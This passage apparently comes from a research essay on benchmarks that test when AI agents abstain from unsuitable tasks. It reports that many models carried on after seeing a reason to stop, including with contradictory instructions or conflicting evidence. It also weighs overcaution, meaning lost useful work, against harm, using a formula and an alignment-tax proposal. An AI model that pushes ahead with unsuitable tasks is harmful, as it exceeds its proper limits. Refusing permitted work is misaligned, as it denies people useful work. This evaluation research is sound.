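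When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting 67% of those pairs right. They got 33% right when the instructions contradicted each other and 28% when the evidence conflicted. Conservative agents depend on noticing such conflicts. The models were also no more likely to abstain from tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than from tasks that only asked for a report.

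Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks than their predecessors but worse at abstaining.

Neither experiment measures the full value of asking, because neither lets the agent receive an answer and finish the task. The coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues included an option to ask for help, but they don't measure it either, because their tasks had no honest solution and so stopping lost no useful work.

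### Measuring the price of caution

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 get almost the same share of pairs right, but one may be much more useful than the other in practice. Let A be the share of suitable tasks an agent completes, and B the share of unsuitable tasks from which it abstains. Suppose a fraction s of all tasks are unsuitable, and each failure to abstain does H times as much harm as a completed task does good. The average benefit per task is then

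(1 − s)A − s(1 − B)H

Claude Opus 4.7 is the better choice when H is above about 20 if 5% of tasks are unsuitable, or above about 100 if only 1% are. This calculation treats every failure to abstain as equally harmful, although some agents simply stopped without explaining why. A better estimate would need the actual harm from each kind of failure and how often unsuitable tasks occur in real use.

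Comparing different models also mixes the effects of caution and skill. Experimenters could instead run one model at several levels of caution, using ordinary and risky tasks in realistic proportions. At each level, they would record how many tasks the model completed and how much harm it did. People would answer its questions, and the experimenters would record how long this took and how many tasks the model then finished. They could also measure the alignment tax directly, as the extra time or computing power the model needs when cautious to complete as many tasks as it does when incautious.

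Repeating this with successive models would show whether the tax rises or falls as they become more capable. The tasks should include some that no trusted person has done, because measuring the tax only on familiar work could miss the main disadvantage of staying close to a trusted policy.

Rare disasters are much harder to account for in trials. If an agent does no harm in n independent trials, experimenters can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below about 3/n. With 144 trials, the limit is about 2%. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take around three million trials without harm, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.
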